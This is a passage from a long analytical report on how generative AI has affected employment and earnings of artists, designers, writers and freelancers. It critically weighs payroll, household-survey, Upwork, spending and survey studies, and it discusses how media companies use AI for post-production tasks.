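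*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), published in the Journal of Cultural Economics in 2026, used event studies to compare artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI. Makridis used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of wages and employment by occupation, which excludes the self-employed, and the American Community Survey, a large household survey that includes them.

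| Outcome | More exposed artists compared with less exposed ones |
|---|---|
| Earnings in the employer survey | Slightly higher, but not distinguishable from zero |
| Earnings in the household survey | Modestly higher in 2023, less so in 2024 |
| Employment | Weaker growth in 2023 in some versions of the analysis |
| Hours in the household survey | Higher from 2022 to 2024 |

The earnings results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' pay, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because the estimates are imprecise. Makridis told the W. P. Carey School of Business in *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) that the standard errors were high and that the study covers only the early days of generative AI. With only a few dozen artistic occupations to compare, the study could also easily miss a moderate loss.

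The employment result resembles displacement more than the other results do, but the pandemic could also explain it. Dancers and actors have low exposure scores, and live entertainment was still recovering in 2023. Rapid rehiring of performers would make employment among composers and animators look weak by comparison, even if AI had not affected it.

The employer survey is also slow to show change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases each year's estimates on six half-yearly rounds of data, so half of the rounds used for 2024 predate ChatGPT. If employers began replacing designers with AI in 2023, the 2024 figures would show only part of the effect.

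The effect on hours is clearer, but AI probably did not start it. Hours in more exposed occupations began to rise in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Image generators came out a few months earlier, but few artists could have changed how much they worked that year because of them. AI could still have helped to sustain the increase. Artists who gave up art altogether may also have dropped out of the comparison, which would raise average hours among those who remained.

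Research on the wider workforce has found the opposite. Dominski and Lee's *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that increases in AI exposure were associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Dominski and Lee updated their exposure scores as AI improved. They also covered all occupations, so artists could be an exception. But the disagreement is another reason to give little weight to the longer hours that Makridis found.

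### California's 114,000 lost jobs

Otis College looked at industries as well as occupations. It found that California's creative economy shrank from 848,000 jobs in late 2022 to about 734,000 in 2025, a loss of 114,000, or 13%. Film, television and sound lost 29.6% of their jobs, and traditional media lost 33.8%. Its definition of the creative economy is much broader than Politano's and includes advertising, architecture, fashion and "new media", a technology sector that accounts for a quarter of the state's creative jobs.

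To find out why the jobs disappeared, Otis used a shift-share analysis. For an industry that starts with E jobs in California, the calculation is:

change = E × g + E × (i − g) + E × (c − i)

Here g is the growth rate of all American jobs, i is the industry's growth rate nationwide, and c is its growth rate in California. The three terms are the national, industry and regional parts.

Suppose an industry loses 18% of its 100,000 jobs in California and 10% of its jobs nationwide, while total American employment grows by 3%. The national part is then a gain of 3,000 jobs, the industry part is a loss of 13,000, and the regional part is a loss of 8,000, for a net loss of 18,000.

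Otis attributed 57,000 lost jobs, half of California's total loss, to the regional part and the other half to industry trends. That second half probably combines the industry and national parts. American employment grew by about 3% over roughly the same period, which would have added around 25,000 creative jobs in California. If the two parts are combined, the industry part alone was a loss of more than 80,000 jobs, and problems shared by creative industries across the country account for more of the loss than the even split suggests.

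The regional figure of 57,000 lost jobs doesn't match Otis's sector figures. The largest California-specific loss Otis reported for any sector was 4,500 jobs, and its definition has nine sectors, so the total could be at most 40,500. Otis may have measured the sector figures differently from the total, but the discrepancy makes the 57,000 less reliable.

### Does this rule out AI?

Otis concluded that AI "is not responsible" for the job losses, but a shift-share analysis can't show that. If AI eliminated a tenth of an industry's jobs in every state, both i and c would fall by 10 percentage points, so the difference between them, and therefore the regional part, would stay the same. The entire AI effect would appear in the industry part, along with the effects of the end of Peak TV and the decline of print.

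AI could affect the regional part only if California lost more jobs to AI than other states did. Otis checked whether California had fallen furthest behind the country in the sectors most exposed to AI. It found no meaningful relationship, and the least exposed sectors had done worst. This is good evidence that AI doesn't explain why California did worse than the rest of the country. But there was little reason to expect it to, since about 21% of Californian businesses used AI in late 2025, almost the same as the national share. The test doesn't address the industry part, where most of any AI effect would be.

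Otis used three different scores to identify the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, and found that they had grown faster than the rest of the economy since 2022. Employment had risen among writers, artists and software developers, and fallen among actors and dancers. If AI were the main cause of creative job losses, the pattern would probably be roughly the opposite.

Otis described the exposed jobs as being in California, but according to its methodology section, the occupational data came from a national household survey. The data may therefore show little about California, where a shrinking film industry could have hurt exposed workers more than elsewhere.

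Software developers could also account for much of the growth. The United States has well over a million of them, several times the number of graphic designers. If a group contained a million developers whose numbers grew by 5% and 300,000 writers and artists whose numbers fell by 10%, it would still gain 20,000 jobs. Otis reported that writers and artists gained jobs too, so developers can't account for all of the growth. Still, separate figures for each occupation would be a much better test than a combined total.

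Household surveys also include the self-employed, so the number of writers could grow while the amount of paid writing falls.

The decline among actors and dancers doesn't show that AI is harmless either. The strikes and the cuts in new series explain much of the actors' losses, which supports Otis's argument, but they don't show how AI affected writers or designers.

Elsewhere in the report, Otis wrote that the downturn was "not primarily" the result of AI. The evidence supports this weaker claim reasonably well. It is compatible with AI having caused a tenth of the losses, or perhaps much more.

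### Young workers in exposed occupations

An occupation can grow overall while becoming much harder to enter. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this pattern in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure score.

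They found no widespread job losses among workers of all ages. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% for the whole sample. This broadly agrees with Otis's finding that exposed occupations have kept growing.

The results were very different for people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap came from growth in the less exposed occupations.

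The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. After 2022, young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, but employers hired fewer young workers into those occupations. This is consistent with employers responding to AI by leaving junior positions unfilled.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table compares the changes in young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

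| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three factors | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. It is hard to say which estimate is best, because exposed occupations tend to employ graduates. If young graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of that effect.

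During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. That reversal was more or less complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't explain the further fall of about 17 points.

The evidence that AI is a cause also becomes stronger over time. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates these data monthly, noted that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 under the researchers' fullest set of controls. It attributed the earlier declines mainly to causes other than AI. For film, too, AI is a plausible cause only from 2024.

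The gap may be smaller in the country as a whole than among ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where the true gap could be zero. The two sources were much closer for professional, information and financial services, with a gap of 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. That group includes most of the creative industries, but also software companies, banks and law firms, which employ far more people.

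Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change this result.

Both results could be right. A graduate who can't find a design job and works in a café instead is employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't change, but there is one fewer young designer. In the ADP data, total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses elsewhere. The unemployment rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm to people trying to start a creative career.

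### What the payroll data show about creative jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave no separate results for creative occupations. Graphic designers, producers and art directors are all in the second most exposed fifth of occupations, where young people's employment fell by 11%. But they are a small part of that group. Its largest occupations are sales managers, general managers and production supervisors, and changes in their employment could easily hide what happened to designers.

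To check whether a slump in technology hiring had caused the gap, the researchers removed computer systems design companies and the whole information sector, which includes creative industries such as film, publishing and broadcasting. The gap shrank only from 19.3 to 16.6 points, so most of it comes from jobs in other industries.

The sample also represents media companies poorly. It leaves out freelancers and, in the main analysis, part-time workers. It also includes very few firms with fewer than ten employees. Firms had to appear in the records every month since January 2021. Film producers often set up a separate company for each production and close it afterwards, so those crews would be missing.

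Even if the 19% gap applied fully to creative industries, it would explain only a small part of their losses. Film and sound recording, broadcasting and streaming, written publishing, and specialized design had about 1.27 million payroll jobs in 2022. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample. If their share was similar in creative industries, a 19% shortfall would be roughly 20,000 jobs, about a tenth of Politano's total. The figure could be higher if creative companies employ more young people, or much lower if education explains half of the gap.

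A study of the media industries offers some support for the age pattern. *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) examined film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting from 2018 to 2024. It used job advertisements that asked for AI skills, which reflect what employers are doing more closely than exposure scores do.

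They found that employment in these industries fell relative to other industries after late 2022. More job advertisements for AI skills were associated with higher employment among men, graduates and mid-career workers, though this link weakened once generative AI arrived. For women, people without degrees, and the youngest and oldest workers, the link was negative or not statistically significant.

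This fits the idea that AI helps established workers more than beginners. But the researchers don't claim that AI caused the differences, and their publishing category includes software companies, which advertise many AI jobs. The study also leaves out design firms and independent artists, because the data combine them with unrelated businesses.

### Images, sound and video

A score based on language models is a reasonable guide for writers, because those models produce text, but it is much less reliable for people who make pictures, music or films. An illustrator's score may depend largely on whether a model can draft emails to clients and suggest ideas, even though image generators threaten the illustration work itself.

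The exposure scores don't always match what AI can now do. Actors score only 0.18 because a language model can't perform a scene, but video generators can now imitate film stars. Composers score 0.70, well above animators at 0.54, although AI can now generate both music and animation.

These errors affect the regressions as well as the rankings. If AI reduces work for actors but a study classifies them as barely exposed, its comparison group will include people who lost work to AI. The more exposed occupations will then compare too favorably, and the estimate of b will be too close to zero.

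Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures of AI exposure, including one designed for image generation. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%, whichever measure they used. The choice of measure therefore matters little for the economy as a whole, but it could matter a great deal within the arts, where two occupations may differ mainly in whether they produce words or pictures.

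A study's end date also matters more for some kinds of work than others. Data up to 2024 cover two years in which clients could use ChatGPT and image generators, so the lack of a clear effect is evidence about writers and illustrators. The same data are almost useless for judging AI video, because usable tools reached the public only at the very end of that period. Otis's data end in 2025, so they miss the film industry's losses in the first half of 2026 and the partial recovery that followed.

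A more direct approach is to measure where AI output competes with human work. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, did this on Pixiv, a Japanese website where illustrators post their work. They compared artists who drew different characters and series, such as Pokémon, and found that those whose subjects attracted more AI-generated images reduced their own uploads by more. These illustrators also began to avoid tags that were popular with AI images and to draw a wider range of subjects. The study measured uploads rather than jobs, and many people on Pixiv draw for fun. But the illustrators it compared would all have the same occupational exposure score, so a regression that compares occupations could not have detected the difference between them.

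## What has AI done to freelance creative work?

AI has taken a substantial share of freelance writing and a smaller share of freelance illustration and graphic design, while demand for freelance video work has held up better. The evidence that AI caused these losses is stronger than the evidence from payroll figures. But it comes mainly from online platforms with workers all over the world, so one can't simply add the losses to Politano's 200,000.

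### Why freelance markets react first

Much of this research is based on Upwork, where a client posts a job such as a logo or a product description and chooses among the freelancers who bid for it. The job usually has a clear end product and a short deadline. The next time the client needs a logo, they can try an image generator first for almost nothing, without having to lay anyone off.

Salaried jobs change more slowly because they combine many tasks. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article by the researchers behind one of the first platform studies, gives answering emails, attending meetings and managing staff as examples. AI may do some of these well, but the employer still needs someone to do the rest. One of the researchers, Xiang Hui, said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) that they chose freelancers because there is "little friction in this marketplace", so a new technology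 should affect it sooner.

### The first studies

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They used difference-in-differences to compare writers and editors with freelancers in less affected occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT. They made the same comparison for designers and artists around the 2022 release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

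| Freelancers | Jobs per month | Earnings per month |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and editors, after ChatGPT | −2.0% | −5.2% |
| Designers and artists, after image generators | −2.1% | −5.2% |

The two results support each other because the tools came out months apart and affected different people. A slump in demand for writing, for example, couldn't explain why designers' earnings fell too. But the average freelancer in the study earned only around $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% fall is about $10.

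Good ratings didn't protect freelancers. Hui and colleagues found suggestive evidence that those with the best records lost the most. They attribute this to AI narrowing the gap in quality between average and excellent freelancers, which gives clients less reason to pay extra for the excellent ones.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found much larger declines by counting the jobs that clients posted. They compared posts for work that AI could automate with posts for "manual-intensive" work, using 1.4 million posts from a large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell 21% relative to manual-intensive jobs. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) breaks this down into 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering.

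After image generators appeared, job posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% on the same relative measure. AI may not account for all of the decline. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* pointed out that the games industry, a major buyer of this kind of work, was in a crisis of its own.

A larger study, *Winners and losers of generative AI*, suggests that clients changed what they hired freelancers to do more than they stopped hiring them. It sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills and found that total demand rose after ChatGPT's release, with growth only in skills that AI complemented or didn't affect. Demand for skills that AI could replace fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend. Posts for writing "About Us" pages dropped by half, according to Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* The University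 of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* reported that posts for more creative kinds of text and video increased.

Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, likewise argued that freelancers with standardized skills are struggling while those with complex expertise adapt. This is compatible with the finding that top-rated freelancers lost the most, because a worker's rating doesn't measure the complexity of the job. A proofreader with hundreds of perfect reviews may have more to lose than a beginner when clients stop buying proofreading.

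### Contracts won and jobs posted

A 2% fall in jobs and a 30% fall in posts can both be right, because Hui and colleagues counted the contracts each freelancer won, while Demirci and colleagues counted the jobs clients advertised. The following invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

- Before ChatGPT, clients post 1,000 writing jobs a month and hire someone for half of them. A thousand freelancers share the 500 contracts, or 0.50 each.
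- Afterwards, clients post 700 jobs and hire someone for 60% of them, which makes 420 contracts. By then 140 freelancers have closed their accounts, so the remaining 860 win 0.49 each.

Posts have fallen by 30%, contracts by 16%, and contracts per remaining freelancer by about 2%. The last figure excludes the 140 people who left the platform and lost all their work there.

The first study has this limitation because Hui and colleagues collected profiles in April 2023 and couldn't include accounts that had closed by then, so they probably missed some of the worst-affected people. They also had no data on work outside Upwork, which could make the harm look larger than it was if freelancers found clients elsewhere.

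Counting job posts has the opposite weakness, because many posts never lead to a hire. If AI mainly discouraged half-serious clients, posts would fall a lot but freelancers would lose little. The 30% is also relative to manual-intensive work, so if clients moved the money they saved on writing into that work, the gap would include its growth as well as the fall in writing.

The studies also cover slightly different periods. Hui and colleagues' data end five months after ChatGPT's release, when losses were still growing. The 2% is best read as an early minimum for losses among people who stayed on the platform, and the 30% as a measure of how quickly client demand fell.

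### Skill and price since 2023

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) extended the evidence by three years. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand for freelancers in the most exposed category, translation, fell by 7.0% relative to an unexposed one. In the last year of data, the gap was 9.6%.

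The number of contracts probably fell by more than 7.0%. More than half of the quarterly records showed no contracts, so Siddiq and Zhang measured demand as the logarithm of the number of contracts plus one. The 7.0% is the fall in the number of contracts plus one. A freelancer who would otherwise have won two contracts in a quarter would win about 1.8, or about 10% fewer.

Siddiq and Zhang mainly asked whether clients now choose freelancers differently. They built a model that predicts a freelancer's contracts from four parts of the profile: self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform, and hourly price. They ran the model with every combination of the four and averaged how much each part changed the prediction.

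Suppose there were only two parts, reputation and price, and the model predicted 2.0 contracts with neither, 2.6 with reputation alone, 2.2 with price alone and 3.0 with both. Reputation adds 0.6 when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.7. By the same method, price contributes 0.3.

| Change in the most exposed category, relative to an unexposed one | Whole period after ChatGPT | Last four quarters |
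|---|---|---|
| Demand | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of the three skill-related parts | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The contributions in this table have to add up to predicted demand, so when demand for translators falls, some contributions must fall too. A profile also reveals its owner's occupation, and the model may not separate a drop in demand for all translators from a drop in the value of a good translator's credentials. The 7.8% decrease for skill therefore doesn't show that clients care 7.8% less about it. The increase for price is more informative because it went against the general decline, although a small shift had begun before ChatGPT.

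A more direct test supports the same conclusion. Siddiq and Zhang compared freelancers with strong and weak profiles and found that the gap in demand between them narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, by a statistically uncertain 3.2% over the whole period and a clearer 7.9% in the last year. So an experienced copywriter finds fewer jobs and faces more competition from people who charge less.

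The study is much weaker evidence about images and sound, because it uses exposure scores for language models. Photography scores 0.02, and audio and music production count as unexposed, so photographers and musicians who lost work to AI would be in the comparison group.

### What companies spend

A freelance platform's records can't show whether a client who disappears has switched to AI or run out of projects. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used the spending records of thousands of companies that manage their expenses through Ramp, where Stevens works. All of them had bought work on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

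Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that used marketplaces in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

The companies that had relied most on freelancers increased their AI spending earliest, as one would expect if they were replacing freelancers with AI. Stevens estimated that these companies spent only $0.03 more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance marketplaces, compared with $0.30 for companies that had relied on freelancers somewhat less.

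The $0.03 figure is doubtful even on Stevens's own numbers. Relative to the least reliant companies, the most reliant cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised the AI share by 0.8 points. That is about $0.05 of added AI spending for each dollar cut from the marketplaces. The $0.03 figure also leaves out the wages of employees who now write the prompts and fix the results.

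A bigger problem is how Stevens chose the companies. Any group selected because it was buying something in 2022 will tend to buy less of it by 2025, because some companies finish their websites and some start-ups hire permanent staff. The effect should be largest among the companies that were spending most, so Stevens's comparison of heavy users with light ones doesn't remove the problem. Stevens acknowledged that the heaviest users' spending was already unusually high in late 2021. Following a similar group from 2018 to 2021 would show how much of the decline happens without AI.

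The shift in spending is real, but it doesn't show that AI caused most of the change. The marketplaces also sell coding and consulting, so the shift isn't specific to creative work. Stevens had no data on employees, despite the word "payrolls" in the title.

### Upwork's account of demand

Upwork gives a more positive account of the market. In February, Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu (2026) wrote in *In-Demand Skills 2026* that AI image and video tools "have not decreased demand for video editing, image editing, or illustration skills". They also reported that in a year, freelancers' earnings had risen by 329% from AI video generation and editing and by 95% from AI image work.

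Upwork takes a cut of what freelancers earn, so it has an interest in persuading them, their clients and its shareholders that demand is healthy. Liu and colleagues' method also couldn't reveal much of a decline. They compared earnings in 2025 with those in 2024, which would miss any work that disappeared in 2023. They inferred stable demand largely from lists of the ten most popular skills, but logo design could stay on such a list even if clients bought half as many logos.

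Liu also worked on *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed report that Upwork produced with OpenAI in November 2026. The report found that posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. The next table, calculated from the report's figures, covers the following year.

| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in that share over a year |
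|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.3% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 1.1% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.5% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 10.0% | +16% |

The order matches what AI could do well at the time. Writing, the first skill that AI made cheap, has lost the most share, and video the least. But shares don't show how many video jobs there were. Illustration's loss of share is hard to reconcile with the February claim, unless the remaining commissions were larger.

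Chin and colleagues found signs that some projects are getting bigger. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related posts than for comparable posts, while hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours. A client who would once have ordered one short clip might now order a set of AI-generated videos with editing and motion graphics. Bigger projects help the freelancers who win them but do little for someone who used to write product descriptions.

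Upwork's financial results show that the new work hasn't replaced what was lost. In 2025, Upwork predicted that the value of work on its platform would grow by 4% to 6% in 2026. Instead, it fell by 1.9% in the first half of the year, and Upwork (2026) told investors in August that simpler work "continues to shift toward automation". Active clients had fallen by 4%, to 763,000.

PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* noted that Upwork had earlier classed about 10% of its volume as more exposed to automation, and that this work was disappearing faster than expected. Total volume in the second quarter was 3.6% lower than a year before. If the entire decline came from the exposed work, that work shrank by roughly a third in a year.

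Some of Upwork's missing clients may never have found the site. The company said in November that people were turning from search engines to AI assistants, which was changing how customers reached it. A freelancer can lose work because of AI even when AI doesn't do the job, much as publishers lose readers to AI answers. Upwork also reported that work by people with AI skills had grown by 55%, to $112 million in the third quarter, only about an eighth of the total.

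### A survey of visual artists

Many illustrators and designers never use a platform like Upwork. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists, including illustrators, graphic designers, animators and tattoo artists, between October 2025 and January 2026. About three-quarters made their living mainly from art, and 218 lived in the United States.

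| Effect of generative AI, according to the artists | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn income | 90% |
| Less job security or less stable clients | 75% |
| Disruption to their employment or business | 61% |
| Lower income | 54% |

The gap between the first and last rows matters because artists can easily believe that AI has reduced their opportunities without knowing of a commission they lost, but most have a fair idea of what they earned. The 54% figure for income is therefore the most reliable of these figures. Another 43% said that AI had left their income about the same. The 54% is broadly in line with the British survey, in which 46% of illustrators said they had lost work to AI.

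Neither survey can show how common the harm is among all artists. Jiang and colleagues recruited 35 people through a convention and trusted contacts. They recruited another 343 through online communities, starting from the social network of the first author, an illustrator. They checked the online recruits' portfolios or other evidence, so the respondents were very likely real professionals. But the researchers presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which they acknowledged could attract people with strong negative views. About 99% of respondents disliked generative AI, and 85% never used it in their work.

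The artists' comments help explain how the losses happen. Some clients sent AI-generated images as a starting point, and a third of respondents said that clients or employers expected work faster. Other artists benefited from the reaction against AI, including an illustrator and printer who gained customers looking for handmade work.

### From freelance work to payroll jobs

AI should reduce payroll jobs later and by less than it reduces freelance work. Suppose an agency has ten designers who each spend a fifth of the week on simple images. If AI takes over those images, it saves the work of two people. The agency might leave two posts empty when people resign, or it might keep all ten designers and take on more clients. A company with a single designer would probably keep that designer, while a freelancer who sold only simple images could lose all their work within months.

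AI can affect salaried artists too. Jiang and colleagues found that pressure to use it came mostly from formal employers, while freelancers' clients often discouraged it because they worried about copyright, quality or reputation. Siddiq and Zhang suggested that skill could also lose some of its value in ordinary employment, since employers choose people by their credentials too, but they didn't test this. Among employees, the closest parallel to what happened to freelancers is the fall in hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

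Freelance work could also grow at the expense of payroll jobs. In an Upwork survey, 77% of business leaders said AI was increasing their need for part-time specialists. If they hire those specialists instead of staff, payroll data will overstate the loss of work, though Upwork has a commercial interest in publicizing such a result.

Some of the lost freelance jobs belong to people outside the United States. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, included 11 people in design and media. Ten of them used AI, and seven said it was replacing work. One designer said a logo that used to take three to five days now took AI 15 minutes at most. An American company that stops buying such logos can reduce a designer's income in Dhaka without changing American employment figures.

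Politano's total probably understates the harm to American creative workers, because the payroll survey leaves out the self-employed. Self-employed people held roughly 130,000 jobs in specialized design in 2022. If all of them had lost 5% of their income, as the early Upwork freelancers did, the loss would equal the income from about 6,500 jobs, compared with the 9,000 payroll jobs that graphic design firms have lost. This is only an illustration, since many of these people design interiors or clothes and may never have used Upwork.

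Counting the self-employed would not fully solve the problem, because a headcount does not measure lost commissions. Brookings noted that freelancers often lack unemployment insurance, so many never appear in benefit claims either.

Payroll data probably understate the losses much more in design than in film, because a far smaller share of film workers are self-employed. The data cover film best, where AI explains little of the decline before 2026, and miss much of the illustration and design work where the evidence that AI has caused losses is stronger.

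## What do media companies use AI for, and what do they admit?

Media companies use AI mostly for office work, marketing and repetitive production tasks whose results are easy to check. Very few American businesses report that AI has reduced their staff, although an employer can cut a junior job even when AI can't do all of it. Politano's claim that media firms are coy about AI is plausible, but it holds better for some uses than others, because a studio has much more reason to hide an AI-written script than software that cleans up footage.

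### Which tasks have moved to AI?

Otis College interviewed more than 20 creative professionals in California between late 2025 and early 2026. They worked in visual effects, animation, motion graphics, software and post-production, the stage that turns footage into a finished film. None said AI had replaced an entire role, but they described it taking over particular tasks, most reliably in post-production.

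| Task | What the worker does | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wire removal | Paints out the cables that hold up a stunt performer | The wire is gone or it isn't |
| Rotoscoping | Traces a figure to cut it out of its background | The outline fits the figure |
| Logging | Notes what each piece of footage contains | The notes match the footage |
| Upscaling | Raises the number of pixels in a picture | The picture is sharp and has no false details |
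| Fitting music | Lengthens or shortens a track to suit a scene | The track ends at the right moment |

Rotoscoping, which involves tracing a figure's outline frame by frame, shows why these tasks suit AI. Film usually runs at 24 frames a second, so a ten-second shot has 240 frames, each with a slightly different outline. Software can trace the outline through the shot, leaving an artist to correct the frames it gets wrong, such as those where hair blows across a bright window. These errors are easy to spot, although correcting them takes skill.

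Other post-production work has no right answer that a supervisor can check at a glance. A colour grade sets the look of a film, and two different grades of the same scene can both be technically perfect even though only one may suit the story. Otis argues that AI models tend to produce what is most common in their training data, while a director wants something specific to one project.

The interviews are good evidence of how people use these tools, but weaker evidence of job losses. Otis interviewed people who were working in these fields, so it probably missed many who had lost their jobs. It also chose fields close to film and technology, which left out journalists, novelists and musicians.

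### The cost of fixing AI's work

AI saves labour only if correcting its output takes less time than doing the work by hand. If a shot takes an artist 40 hours and the AI version needs 12 hours of repairs, the studio saves 28 hours. If the repairs take 45 hours, the studio loses 5 hours.

The owner of a visual effects company gave Otis an example of the second kind. A high-profile television production had 15 artists "fixing the AI", and the owner said their pay cancelled out any savings. Otis went slightly further and wrote that the production had spent more than the traditional method would have cost. This is one person's account of one production, and the owner sells traditional effects work, which is a reason to favor that conclusion. But it shows how a studio could adopt AI and still employ about as many artists as before.

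Otis calls this extra work an "automation tax" and expects it to fall as the technology improves, though it also says better models won't remove the underlying problem. Both could be true if checking gets faster but someone still has to decide whether a shot matches what the director wanted.

Employers can also spend less time fixing AI output by accepting worse work. A motion graphics director recalled a superior saying that at some point "you just have to say it's good enough". AI can therefore reduce paid work without matching the quality of what it replaces.

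### How a junior post disappears

A video editor told Otis, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore", and said the employer had recommended AI tools instead. The employer didn't need the tools to do everything an assistant does.

Suppose an assistant editor works 40 hours a week, with 26 spent logging, transcribing and resizing footage and 14 spent preparing files and solving problems for the editor. AI takes over the 26 hours of routine work, but a person needs 5 hours to check it, so 19 hours of work remain. If the editor takes on 12 of those hours and the company decides it doesn't need the other 7, the assistant's job disappears even though AI has automated only some of its tasks.

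This makes Otis's summary that AI "is replacing tasks, not workers" too reassuring. If AI replaces enough of a junior worker's tasks, an employer may have no reason to employ one. The employer can cut the job by not hiring an assistant for the next production, which would fit the fall in hiring of young workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

Otis says entry-level jobs are not yet shrinking in this way at scale, and that employers were already merging specialist jobs into broader ones before AI. The loss of one assistant doesn't show how common such losses are. The long-term damage could exceed the immediate loss, because assistants learn by working beside experienced editors, and a company that stops hiring assistants will eventually have fewer editors to choose from.

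### How many firms use AI?

Otis took its figures on AI use from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts every two weeks. The Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks.

| Industry | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| Publishing, including software | 46% |
| Film and sound recording | 43% |
| Broadcasting | 41% |
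| Performing arts and sport | about 20% |
| All American businesses | 20% |

Otis dates its table to 2024, but the survey introduced this question in November 2025, so the figures must be more recent. They agree well with the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which gives a rate of 39.7% for the information sector and 19.8% for all businesses in early May 2026. The differences between the three media industries are too small to mean much, and publishing may come first because it includes software companies.

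The change in the survey question also exaggerates the growth in AI use. In late 2023, 13.8% of information businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). But at that time the survey asked only about producing goods or services, which would exclude using AI to write a marketing email. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, notes that the national rate was 10% in September 2025 under the old question and 17.3% in November under the new one. If the new wording raised the information sector's rate by the same proportion, 39.7% would be about 23% on the old measure. AI use in the sector would then have risen by about two-thirds since 2023, instead of nearly tripling.

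AI use has grown slowly since the change. The information sector's rate didn't rise significantly between December 2025 and May 2026, and about 42% of its businesses expected to be using AI six months later. Businesses have recently been fairly accurate in such predictions. TechInformed, reporting on research by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, said just over 20% of all businesses had expected to be using AI by the second quarter of 2026, and just over 21% were.

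These rates are shares of businesses, so a two-person production company counts as much as Disney. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the 18% of firms that used AI had 32% of employees. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% used it. Most people who work for a big studio or broadcaster therefore probably work for a company that uses AI somewhere.

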